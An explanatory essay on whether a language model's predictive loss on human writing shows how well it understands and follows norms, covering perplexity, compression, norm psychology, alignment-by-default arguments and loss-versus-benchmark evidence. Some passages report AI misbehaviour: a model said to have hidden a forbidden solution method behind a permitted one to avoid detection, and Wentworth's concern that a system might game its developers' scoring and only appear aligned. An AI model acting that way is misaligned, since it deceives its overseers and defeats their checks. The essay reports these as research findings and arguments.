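# Can predictive loss on human-written text measure how well a language model understands norms?

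## What is predictive loss, and what counts as understanding a norm?

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The large models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learned mostly by making these predictions on enormous collections of human writing. Predictive loss is the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Anyone who can run a model and read its probabilities can compute the loss on any body of text, without writing test questions or paying people to mark answers.

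Much human writing is about how people ought to behave. In court judgments, advice columns and etiquette guides, people state norms, apply them and argue over them. A model that predicts such text very well might therefore understand the norms, and might also follow them when given a task. Much of the difficulty in testing this arises because "understanding a norm", unlike predictive loss, has no exact definition.

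### Loss, perplexity and bits per character

Models handle text in tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to other tokens. To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the passage and repeats. To score text that a person has already written, the program looks up the probability that the model gave to the person's token at each position, then continues with the person's text as context.

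A token's cost is minus the logarithm of that probability. With logarithms to base 2 the cost comes out in bits: a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, a token with probability 1/8 costs 3, and a token the model was certain of costs nothing. Predictive loss is the average cost. For a text of N tokens,

predictive loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token i | all earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over every token in the text. Lower is better. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers to push this same quantity down.

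If a model treats each word of the sign "Please do not litter" as a token and gives the four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, their losses are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits. The total is 7 bits, so the average loss is 7/4, or 1.75 bits per token.

Perplexity is the same figure in another form:

perplexity = 2^(predictive loss in bits per token)

For the sign, the perplexity is 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is 1 if the model always gives the correct token a probability of 1, and it equals the vocabulary size if the model always gives every token the same probability. It is infinite if the model gives a probability of zero to even one token that occurs in the text. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka cautions that the "number of choices" is only an intuition, since real distributions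 vary widely from one position to the next.

Both figures depend on how a model cuts up the text. A second model might split "litter" into "lit" and "ter" and still give the sign as a whole the same probability. Its 7 bits now spread over five tokens, and its perplexity falls to 2^(7/5), about 2.6, although it predicts the sign no better. The remedy is to divide by a length that belongs to the text itself. If T is the number of characters,

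bits per character = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token i | all earlier tokens)

The sign has 20 characters, counting spaces, so both models score 7/20, or 0.35 bits per character.

The distortion can be very large. *Language Models*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example using simple models that count which tokens follow which in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. On held-out text, meaning text kept back from training, perplexity was 6.4 for a model working in single characters, 282 for one working in word fragments and 2,481 for one working in whole words. Per byte, which for plain English letters is the same as per character, they scored 2.68, 2.58 and 2.81 bits, so the word-fragment model was the best of the three. In 1951, Claude Shannon used experiments with human guessers to estimate that printed English carries roughly 1 bit per character, and modern models do better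 than that on web text.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used bits per character to compare 31 public models from different organisations, and found that this measure tracked their benchmark scores. The study also gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, because more context makes prediction easier, and used recent texts to lower the chance that they were in a model's training data.

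Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because writers usually have several reasonable ways to continue a text. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) gives the standard decomposition of expected loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the text, which is unpredictability that no model can remove. The second is a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Only the penalty measures the model's error, and it can't be calculated from a single score because nobody knows the true probabilities of human writing. Comparing two models on the same text is still sound, because the entropy is the same for both. Comparing one model's loss on tenancy agreements with its loss on advice columns is much less reliable, because a lower loss on the agreements may only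 mean that they are more repetitive.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

The bits in these formulas correspond to actual binary digits in a compressed file. A technique called arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a program for compressing files. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each word on the sign, keeps the part assigned to that word, whose share equals the word's probability. "Please" had a probability of 1/2, so the encoder keeps half the interval. It then keeps a quarter of what remains for "do", half of that for "not", and an eighth of that for "litter", which leaves an interval 1/128 wide. About seven binary digits are enough to pick out a number inside it, and a recipient with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the sign exactly. Better predictions leave a wider interval, which takes fewer digits to specify. Delétang, Ruoss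 and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that training a model to lower its loss is the same as training it to compress. According to Hurwitz and colleagues, the common tool gzip shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the best neural compressor shrinks it to about 97.

The recipient needs the model to decompress the text, and models are big. When Delétang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, the compressed text was 8.9% of the original size, but counting the model as part of the file brought the total to about fourteen times the original. Good compression also doesn't require much knowledge of the subject. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained mostly on text, shrank patches of greyscale photographs to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG,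 but it would be odd to infer from this that Chinchilla could recognise what was in the photographs.

### Base models and post-trained models

Training on prediction alone produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, as if continuing a worksheet. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of post-training. In the first, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. In the second, people compare two possible continuations, and further training moves the model towards the one they preferred. The textbook's example concerns a norm. A user asks how to embezzle money, and the accepted continuation calls embezzlement a felony and declines to help, while the rejected one starts with fake expense reports. Developers can also make a model a better agent by rewarding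 it for completing tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as sending messages or running programs.

Loss is most meaningful for base models, before post-training. Huang and colleagues point out that a post-trained model is no longer a general-purpose compressor, because it models responses to queries rather than arbitrary text, so they concentrated on base models. But the public mostly uses post-trained models, which developers have deliberately trained to respond differently to requests like the one about embezzlement.

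### What people do, what they approve of and what the law requires

A norm is a standard of conduct that a group expects its members to meet. It may be moral, legal or conventional, like driving on the left. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes norms as written or unwritten rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. More loosely, "norm" can also mean what most people do.

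*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguished descriptive norms, what most people do, from injunctive norms, what most people approve or disapprove of. In a littering experiment, the researchers put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital parking garage and watched what 139 returning drivers did with them. When the researchers had covered the floor with rubbish beforehand, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. Drawing attention to the floor widened the gap. Among drivers who had just seen a stranger drop a handbill, 54% littered when the floor was dirty and 6% when it was clean. General disapproval of littering presumably stayed the same throughout, while the evidence about what other people did there changed.

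FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, reports a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again affected littering. Cialdini and colleagues had expected a single piece of litter in a clean place to make people litter less, by drawing attention to how clean the place was, and their data suggested this but were inconclusive. In the replication, however, even one piece could lead people to litter.

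The law is separate from both what people do and what they disapprove of. Many states and cities fine people for littering, whether the floor is filthy or clean. All three can differ for cigarette ends. Many smokers drop them and bystanders often let it pass, but the law may still count them as litter.

Another reason behaviour is a poor guide to norms is that people can respond to a norm without following it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of the Ik, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine. Starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. An observer would have recorded no sharing, yet the norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone. A behaviour can also be common without being a norm. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but the entry treats this as a shared habit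 because people brush regardless of what others expect.

Training on next-token prediction does not distinguish between these. Human writing mixes reports of what people did with praise, blame and quotations from statutes, and a model lowers its loss by predicting any of them. A model could learn to predict, correctly, that a driver in a dirty garage will probably drop a handbill, without understanding that people disapprove of it.

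Norms also vary between groups and change over time. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations, such as laughing at a funeral or eating in a library. It collected separate ratings of how appropriate and how common each behaviour was. The ratings of appropriateness varied between societies. In the 26 societies with comparable data from twenty years earlier, norms had loosened overall but tightened for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A model can therefore lower its loss on old text by predicting a standard that people have since dropped.

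### Stating a norm, judging by it and following it

Saying that a model "understands" the norm against littering could mean that it can answer questions about the norm. For example, it can say that people disapprove of dropping a handbill in a car park. This is norm knowledge, the ability to say, when asked, what a norm requires or how people would judge an act.

They could also mean that the model can judge particular cases, such as whether it is littering to leave a finished novel on a park bench for the next reader, or to bury an apple core in a wood. No posted rule settles these cases, so the model has to work out what the norm is for and which facts matter. People will disagree about some cases.

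Or they could mean that the model follows the norm. Suppose an agent is organising an outdoor concert, and cancelling the clean-up crew would bring it under budget. Nobody has mentioned litter. Following the norm means acting as it requires during such a task, without being prompted by a question.

Psychologists and philosophers who study human norms draw similar lines. The diagram in Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025), *Supplement to The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, separates a database of norms from reasoning about rules and from the motivation to comply. Westra and Andrews (2023), in *Rule-ish Patterns in the Psychology of Norms*, list compliance, enforcement and commentary among the behaviours that norms produce. They see why theorists want to explain these behaviours by a single cause, a rule represented in the mind, but they do not think that norm psychology should rest on one.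 In people, a test of commentary often does not double as a test of compliance, as it might if both had the same cause. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms cites Richard LaPiere's 1934 report of a sharp divergence between widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States and the tolerant behaviour he witnessed.

Inferring good conduct from low predictive loss takes three steps. The first is to infer that a model with a low loss on norm text knows the norms that the text expresses. The second is to infer that a model that knows the norms can judge cases by them, including cases unlike those it has read about. The third is to infer that a model that judges cases correctly will act on its judgement when it has a task to finish. A knowing–acting gap, a difference between how well a model states or applies a norm when asked and how well it follows the norm when acting, would appear at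 the third step. Post-training is also most likely to affect this step, because it can change what a model does while leaving what it knows largely unchanged.

Each inference could be fairly good and the overall inference from loss to conduct could still fail. Suppose that, across many models, low loss correlates with knowledge at 0.8, knowledge with judgement at 0.8, and judgement with conduct at 0.8. These correlations are strong by most standards, but the correlation between low loss and good conduct could still be anything from 1 down to about −0.35. Evidence for each step is therefore not enough, and researchers also have to measure loss and conduct in the same family of models.

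## Why expect a better predictor of human text to understand norms?

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human writing is full of praise, blame, promises and excuses.
2. To predict such writing well, a model has to represent the standards behind it.
3. So a model that predicts human writing better will have a better model of human norms.

Human writing is full of praise and blame, but it is less clear whether predicting it requires a model of the standards behind them. Suppose a warden in a story stops a driver who has dropped a handbill, and the text then says that the warden either "fined" or "forgave" him. In some versions the driver says the wind took it, and in others he says he couldn't be bothered to find a bin. A model that ignores excuses and gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit on that word. A model that has learned that people forgive accidents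 more readily than laziness might give the right word a probability of 7/8, for a loss of about 0.19 bits. Training reduces loss, so it favours the model that tracks excuses.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used a detective story to illustrate why predicting text well takes understanding, as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) recount in *Why We Care About Understanding*. To predict how the story ends, a model needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in it.

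### Harry Law's case for alignment by default

Harry Law applies this reasoning to norms in the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026). A promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for an answer, and an excuse admits a standard while claiming an exception. He argues that a model that learns how these exchanges go learns the relations between them. The individual texts don't have to be wise. A Reddit post saying that taxes are dumb contains no moral philosophy, but a model trained on millions of such posts learns what people complain about and how others respond.

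Law calls the result a "normative prior", meaning a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how ideas like help and harm relate. The model learns it as a by-product of prediction. This definition includes both what people do and what they approve of, which the littering experiment by Cialdini and colleagues separated.

Law also argues that a model can't learn language without learning norms. Words get their meaning from how people use them, so knowing what "please" means is partly knowing that someone who says it expects a response. This argument is convincing for the norms of conversation. Law grants that a model may master those without learning a full framework of fairness or honesty. He suggests only that the two may lie on a continuum, and much of his case depends on that suggestion.

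The essay is broadly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human aims and values. Law thinks that pretraining (the initial training on prediction) already gives a model a representation of helpful behaviour, because people have written so much about it, and that post-training selects this behaviour and makes it the default. The standard view is that pretraining supplies raw ability and post-training adds the good behaviour. Law says people should expect partial alignment from systems trained in these two stages.

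He names two observations that would refute his view. One is a base model whose tendency towards human behaviour stays the same however the prompt is framed. The other is an agent trained on nothing of human origin, including language, demonstrations and feedback, that post-training could align as easily as a language model. Both are weak tests, because any competent base model will write differently after a sermon than after a ransom note, and it is hard to see where an agent with no human input would get human norms.

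Law's prediction about scale is more useful. If he is right, some gains in alignment should come from better pretraining, without more work on post-training. *Are base models aligned by default?* (2026), an experiment inspired by his essay, found that larger base models lean further towards refusing harmful requests. Law also cites *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which found that base models predict people's choices in repeated games better than post-trained models do.

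Evidence on how far pretraining persists is mixed. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) measures how well models compress their different training datasets. It finds that further training worsens a model's compression of the small alignment dataset much more than its compression of the enormous pretraining dataset. The effect is stronger for larger models and larger pretraining datasets. This agrees with Law's view that post-training leaves most of the base model in place. But models revert to the whole of human writing, including the parts that alignment training was meant to suppress.

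*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) found that models pretrained with extra text showing AI in a good light remained better aligned after post-training than models that had received post-training alone. The result held up less well in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). That study used three copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, another on the same number about AIs choosing badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through the same reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly, and on one chat benchmark the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones.

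The experiment shows that what a model has read can affect its answers to questions while making little difference to its conduct. It doesn't refute Law, because the documents were synthetic and about AI, and they contained very little text compared with what a model reads about how people should behave.

### Wentworth's more guarded version

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a related argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He estimated about a 10% chance that ordinary methods would produce an aligned AI, and perhaps half that in the long run.

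Wentworth, writing about human values in general, began by imagining an extreme predictor, a simulation that follows every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they say and do, including every apology. Human values would be somewhere in the simulation, as they are in the people, but nobody could pick out the part that corresponds to them. Predictive power alone therefore guarantees very little. Using the values also requires what Wentworth calls the embedding, a way of locating them inside the model.

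Wentworth was more hopeful about real neural networks, because they lack the capacity to track every molecule. Networks trained only to predict often end up with a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. He explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, meaning that it keeps the information that matters at a distance and discards the rest, such as the exact pattern of the bark. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictors would develop a similarly simple embedding of human values.

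In the comments, he said he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less confident about the values themselves, because cultures differ far more over values than over what counts as a tree. A good predictor would almost certainly learn what a wrapper, a park and a passer-by are, but it is less certain that it would learn, in a form anyone could use, what is wrong with leaving the wrapper in the park.

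Even if the model did learn human values, Wentworth gave only a 10–20% chance that later training would make the system act on them. Developers would have to train it on data about what people want, and such data is always an imperfect stand-in. The system could score well by using its model of human values, or by modelling how the developers collect and score the data. For it to use human values, the data must be accurate enough to make them a useful guide, but too noisy to reveal how the scoring works. He warned that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He thought the most likely failure was a system that appears to do what people want. Multiplying the 70% chance that the model learns human values by 10–20% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. So in his estimate, most of the difficulty comes after the model has learned human values.

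A model trained on text has an advantage over a simulation of molecules because, as a commenter on the post observed, it has seen people use the phrase "human values" and will have built some concept to go with it. The same should hold for "rude", "unfair" and "illegal". But the commenter also called human values, as people use the term, a mess of contradictions. They expected an AI that pursued the average YouTube video's version of human values to display a lot of virtue and improve the world little. People write about norms partly to look good, and a predictor has to learn that too.

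### Understanding as predictive compression

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a system understands a domain if it has a mental model of how the parts of the domain relate, and the model helps it predict and compress data from the domain. Their main example is Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. Data can also be shortened without such a model, since a stenographer could have rewritten Brahe's catalogue in shorthand without learning anything about planets.

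They set out the idea in terms of description length. If M is a model and D is the data, the full cost in bits is

total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the model's own description and L(D | M) is the predictive loss on the data, added up over the whole text instead of averaged. The model compresses the data if the total is less than the length of the raw data.

People need L(M) to be small as well, because they have to remember what they understand, show it to others and teach it. Predictive loss does not include this term. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect systems trained mainly for accuracy to reach what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to explain or pass on. Such a model might correctly predict how people would react to someone burying an apple core in a wood without containing a compact reason for that reaction.

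One objection is that a zip program compresses text without understanding any of it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that even a zip program exploits real patterns, such as repeated strings and common symbols. These patterns are in the writing, though, and are unrelated to what the writing is about. Compressors can exploit very different structures in the same data, so we have to ask which structure a given compressor has found. A language model can save bits on court judgments by learning citation formats and judges' stock phrases, much as the stenographer would, or by learning what makes a driver negligent. Both lower the loss, and Queloz and Beckmann conclude that predictive success alone does not establish understanding. They also look for explanations that appeal to principles, success on hard and hypothetical cases, and errors that follow a pattern.

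Queloz and Beckmann argue that this account fits moral understanding, even though Aristotle held that a person of practical wisdom judges particular cases well without applying explicit rules. They think such a person has a compressed sense of which features matter, rather than a memory of every predicament they have met, and uses it to anticipate what a new situation calls for. That seems right, but it uses "prediction" loosely. Loss measures how well a model predicts what somebody wrote about a situation, and writers are often wrong about what it called for.

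Planets also provide a counterexample to the claim that predicting data well requires understanding what produces it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model trained on orbits that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. When the researchers adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, it showed no leaning towards Newton's mechanics, and the force law that best fitted its answers made no physical sense. A language model might likewise predict verdicts and apologies from regularities that have little to do with the norms involved.

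A defender of the argument can point to the variety of human writing. Kepler's laws are enough to predict how planets move, but Newton's work better if you also have to predict tides and falling objects. Similarly, a shortcut that works on court judgments may fail on novels, advice columns and quarrels between neighbours, so a model trained to predict all of these is more likely to represent the norms they share. This makes the second premise more plausible for a large model trained on many kinds of text than for a small one trained on a single kind. It doesn't show which norms a particular model has represented, or how well.

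### Statutes and judgments as a record of norms

Several legal scholars think that legal text is especially useful for teaching models about norms. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out that courts test legal rules in real disputes, and that each ruling helps settle what a rule means. Developers already include statutes, judgments and legal treatises in pretraining data.

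Boeglin (2026) adds in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* that the law supplies both general principles and a huge number of authoritative applications of them, which no rival moral theory can offer. He also expects lawyers to agree about whether an act is legal more often than people agree about whether it is ethical, and notes that US appeals courts uphold over 90% of the federal trial decisions they review. That figure probably overstates the agreement, because appeals courts defer to trial courts on many points.

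Boeglin's most relevant argument is that watching judges arguably reveals what is legal, because their decisions settle the matter. Ethics is different, since people often don't do what they should. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". If Holmes was right, predicting rulings well is almost the same as knowing the law. Boeglin calls the definition controversial. One reason to doubt it is that a judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to predict her own ruling.

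*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares precedent to training data, since judges and language models both extend past patterns to new cases. But precedents sometimes support several outcomes equally well, and a judge then must choose among them on grounds such as justice or policy. A low loss on past judgments is weak evidence that a model would choose well in those cases.

The law also covers only some norms. Boeglin acknowledges that it is much clearer about what people must not do than about what they should do, that it permits much unethical conduct, and that in some countries it supports racial or religious discrimination. Statutes may also set exact limits because courts need them, so a model that learned only the limit would miss the purpose of the rule. None of these scholars claims that reading the law makes an AI system obey it. Kolt and colleagues want developers to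 deliberately design AI systems to comply with the law, and note that existing evaluations mostly measure skill at legal tasks rather than whether agents obey the law while doing other work.

### Voicing a norm and being bound by it

A model that has learned human norms from text may still not be bound by them, as Harry Law recognises. An actor can play a saint and a villain equally well without being a saint. The pseudonymous writer Janus had developed a similar view of language models in the essay *Simulators* in September 2022. The blog Astral Codex Ten summarises this view as saying that GPT models produce whichever character the text seems to require and are not agents with goals of their own.

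The training objective makes this problem worse. Human writing includes ransom notes, forged references and letters from con artists, and a model that could write only honest letters would predict these badly. Lowering the loss on all human writing therefore makes a model better at imitating bad people as well as good ones.

Law replies that a model which has learned the full range of human behaviour has also learned the distinctions that post-training needs. When a base model continues a disturbing prompt in a disturbing way, it does what a good model of human writing should do. When nobody is steering it elsewhere, he argues, its most likely output still reflects human norms. This may well explain why post-training works, but Law thereby concedes that prediction alone doesn't make a model follow any norm. Someone can also use the same range of behaviour to select a villainous character,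 and Law accepts that hostile retraining can remove the effects of post-training with surprisingly little data.

A different worry is that an agent could understand a norm and still be indifferent to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. In one of his thought experiments, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything into paperclips. Such an AI might understand exactly why people object.

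Law accepts that this is logically possible but thinks it misleading about language models. He argues that their competence consists in putting human norms to use, so they may not be able to be indifferent to those norms. This is the weakest part of his case, because someone can use the norms of conversation fluently while breaking moral norms, and the fluency often helps. A swindler, for example, has to understand promises very well, because the fraud works only if the victim relies on one. Law's reply also applies much better to a system that only predicts text than to an agent that developers have rewarded for completing tasks.

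Law does maintain that the norms a model inherits stay with it when developers turn it into an agent. His evidence is that the failures of recent agents look human. One of his examples is Mythos, a model Anthropic described in April 2026. In rare cases it reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. Law compares this to the shortcuts of a desperate professional, and says that models inherit all of us, not only the best of us. He may be right about where the behaviour comes from. But a model can hide a forbidden method behind a permitted one only if it represents which is which, so these cases are evidence that Mythos knew the norm it was breaking.

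Even if the argument succeeds, it mainly supports the inference from low loss to norm knowledge. It gives some support to the inference from knowledge to judgement, because a model that had captured a norm's structure should be able to handle unfamiliar cases. But the loss doesn't show whether the model has captured that structure or only the habits of people who write about the norm. The argument gives very little support to the inference from judgement to conduct, a step for which Law relies on post-training and which Wentworth thought unlikely to succeed. The argument implies that norm knowledge will improve as loss falls, but it doesn't establish by how much, or whether a small difference in loss between two models is meaningful.

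## Does loss on a body of text predict ability in its subject?

Loss on a body of text closely predicts ability in its subject for web text, computer code and mathematics. The best evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared 31 base models. For each subject, they measured the models' loss in bits per character on a large body of text and ran the same models on benchmarks. Within each subject, loss and average benchmark score had a correlation of about −0.95, meaning that models with lower loss scored higher.

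| Subject | Text for measuring loss | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | Five, including trivia and science questions |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code, mainly Python | Three, on writing Python |
| Mathematical reasoning | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | Four, from school word problems to competition problems |

Norms were not one of the three subjects. One of the knowledge benchmarks, an exam collection called MMLU, includes questions on law and moral disputes, but its single score also covers chemistry, history and dozens of other subjects.

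### How far to trust the correlation

Huang and colleagues used recent text because developers rarely disclose what their models were trained on. They gave every model the same amount of context because the benchmark questions are short, and reading longer passages would have lowered a model's loss without improving its benchmark scores.

They tested only base models, partly because of a common belief that models acquire their intelligence in pretraining and that it changes little afterwards. They therefore did not test how well a base model's loss predicts the scores of an assistant trained from it.

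A model can also score higher than its loss predicts if its training data included the test. To detect this, the researchers looked at the 20% of tokens in each test item to which a model assigned the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities were fairly high, the model had probably trained on the item. The check flagged Alibaba's Qwen models on two mathematics benchmarks, and the researchers left them out when fitting the line for mathematics. DeepSeek's coding models also scored above the line on two benchmarks. The researchers suspected that these models had trained on similar tasks, but had no reliable way to check. The same could easily happen with norms, since a developer can train a model on ethics questions without changing its loss on advice columns much.

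A correlation of −0.95 means that differences in loss account for about 90% of the variation in scores. That is impressive for models from different organisations with different designs, but the general-purpose models ranged from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, and a high correlation is easier to get when ability varies widely. When the researchers averaged over all three subjects, the fitted line's predictions were off by an average of about 3 percentage points. So if the line predicts that one model will score 2 points higher than another, the order could easily be wrong.

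Scale might also explain much of the correlation. Bigger models with more training are better at both predicting text and answering questions on almost every subject, so loss on mathematics papers might track mathematical ability only because both track general ability. Huang and colleagues tested this indirectly by pairing benchmarks with the wrong text. The correlation became much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. Even a slight mismatch weakened the correlation, which for MMLU scores was −0.93 with loss on textbooks and −0.89 with loss on web pages. When models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone.

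Loss on a body of text therefore partly measures ability in that text's subject. This is encouraging for measuring knowledge of norms with text about norms, but it also means we can't assume the −0.95 correlation carries over to norms. It also isn't obvious which texts would match which tests. Court judgments, for example, may be a poor match for questions about how to treat a friend. Finding enough text should be easier, because the correlation for knowledge stopped improving at about 3 million characters, roughly the length of five or six novels.

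Law is probably the easiest kind of norm to test this way. Courts regularly publish new judgments, so researchers can find text that no model has trained on, and law exams have agreed answers. Huang and colleagues did not test law, but their result for MMLU suggests that loss on legal textbooks, which state and explain the rules, might predict law exam scores better than loss on judgments.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) examined models trained on chemical data. Their loss fell as the researchers added parameters, data or computing power, but their performance on chemistry tasks varied widely, and the study concluded that loss alone didn't reliably predict it. Huang and colleagues tested general models directly, whereas the chemistry study first adapted its models to each task, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the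 chemistry result is a reason to be careful about assuming that loss predicts ability in every subject as it does in code.

Individual benchmarks are noisy too, particularly for small models. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and checked its loss-based conclusions about training settings against eight benchmarks. The benchmarks mostly agreed with the loss results, but accuracy on a single benchmark fluctuated from one saved copy of a model to the next. One of the eight, SocialIQA, has questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, which is fairly close to norm knowledge. A researcher who relied on SocialIQA alone might miss a real relationship with loss.

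### Equal loss, unequal ability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their progress and agree on limits. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most modern AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. He also published OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, the average loss per token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

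Those figures come from code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured 13 models on held-out text from its own codebase. They calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from early 2026. The breakthroughs in mathematics suggest that loss on one kind of text can track progress well outside it, but they are not evidence about norms.

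Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his company's data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which developers reward a model for good results. The figures below are Kaplan's, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is a general ability score, one number that summarises results on many benchmarks.

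| Model | Pretraining loss | General ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

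In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the general ability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and the loss of its base model. Together, the two accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. But at a fixed loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models were improving. About half of the progress therefore came from something that the base model's loss didn't reflect.

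Ivanov got similar results from loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, because models that did well on one did well on the others. This seems to conflict with the weak correlations that Huang and colleagues found for mismatched text. The results probably differ because Ivanov was predicting a general score, while Huang and colleagues were predicting scores in particular subjects. Researchers who find that loss on norm text predicts scores on an ethics benchmark should therefore check whether loss on code predicts them just as well. If it does, the result may only show that more capable models do better on ethics benchmarks.

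Loss can also be high for reasons unrelated to ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". As Ivanov notes, such a model would have infinite perplexity. A similar problem could arise with norms. A model that gives insults a very low probability will predict real quarrels badly, even if it can explain why people find the insults offensive.

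Agents can also make up for poor prediction by using tools. For example, an agent that can look up a littering by-law doesn't need to predict its wording well. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) counts the bits that a whole system, including any tools, retrieved documents or automatic checks, needs to reproduce a target. In five small experiments, on tasks such as chess and question answering, these additions lowered the count.

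### Coverage

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. If the model almost never produces a good response, training has little to reward. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the success of post-training therefore depends on coverage, which is roughly whether a model gives good responses enough probability to turn up in a reasonable number of attempts.

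Let p(y | x) be the probability of response y to request x in some reference distribution, such as the replies of competent people, and let q(y | x) be the model's probability for the same response. For N attempts, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability, over requests x and reference responses y, that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N

Cov_N is the share of reference responses that the model makes at least N times too rare. Despite the name, lower is better.

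Suppose a town's litter office gets ten questions equally often, and each has one correct reply. Nine are routine, and the tenth concerns an odd exemption. Model A gives the correct reply a probability of 1/4 on every question. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on the nine routine questions and 1/1,024 on the tenth.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per reply | 2 bits | 1 bit |
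| Correct on a single attempt | 25% | 90% |
| Cov_16 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Correct at least once in 16 attempts | 99% | 90% |

Model B has half the loss and is the better choice for a single reply. But if developers sample 16 replies to each question and reward the correct ones, Model A will nearly always produce at least one correct reply. Model B will almost never answer the tenth question correctly, so this training can do little to correct that failure.

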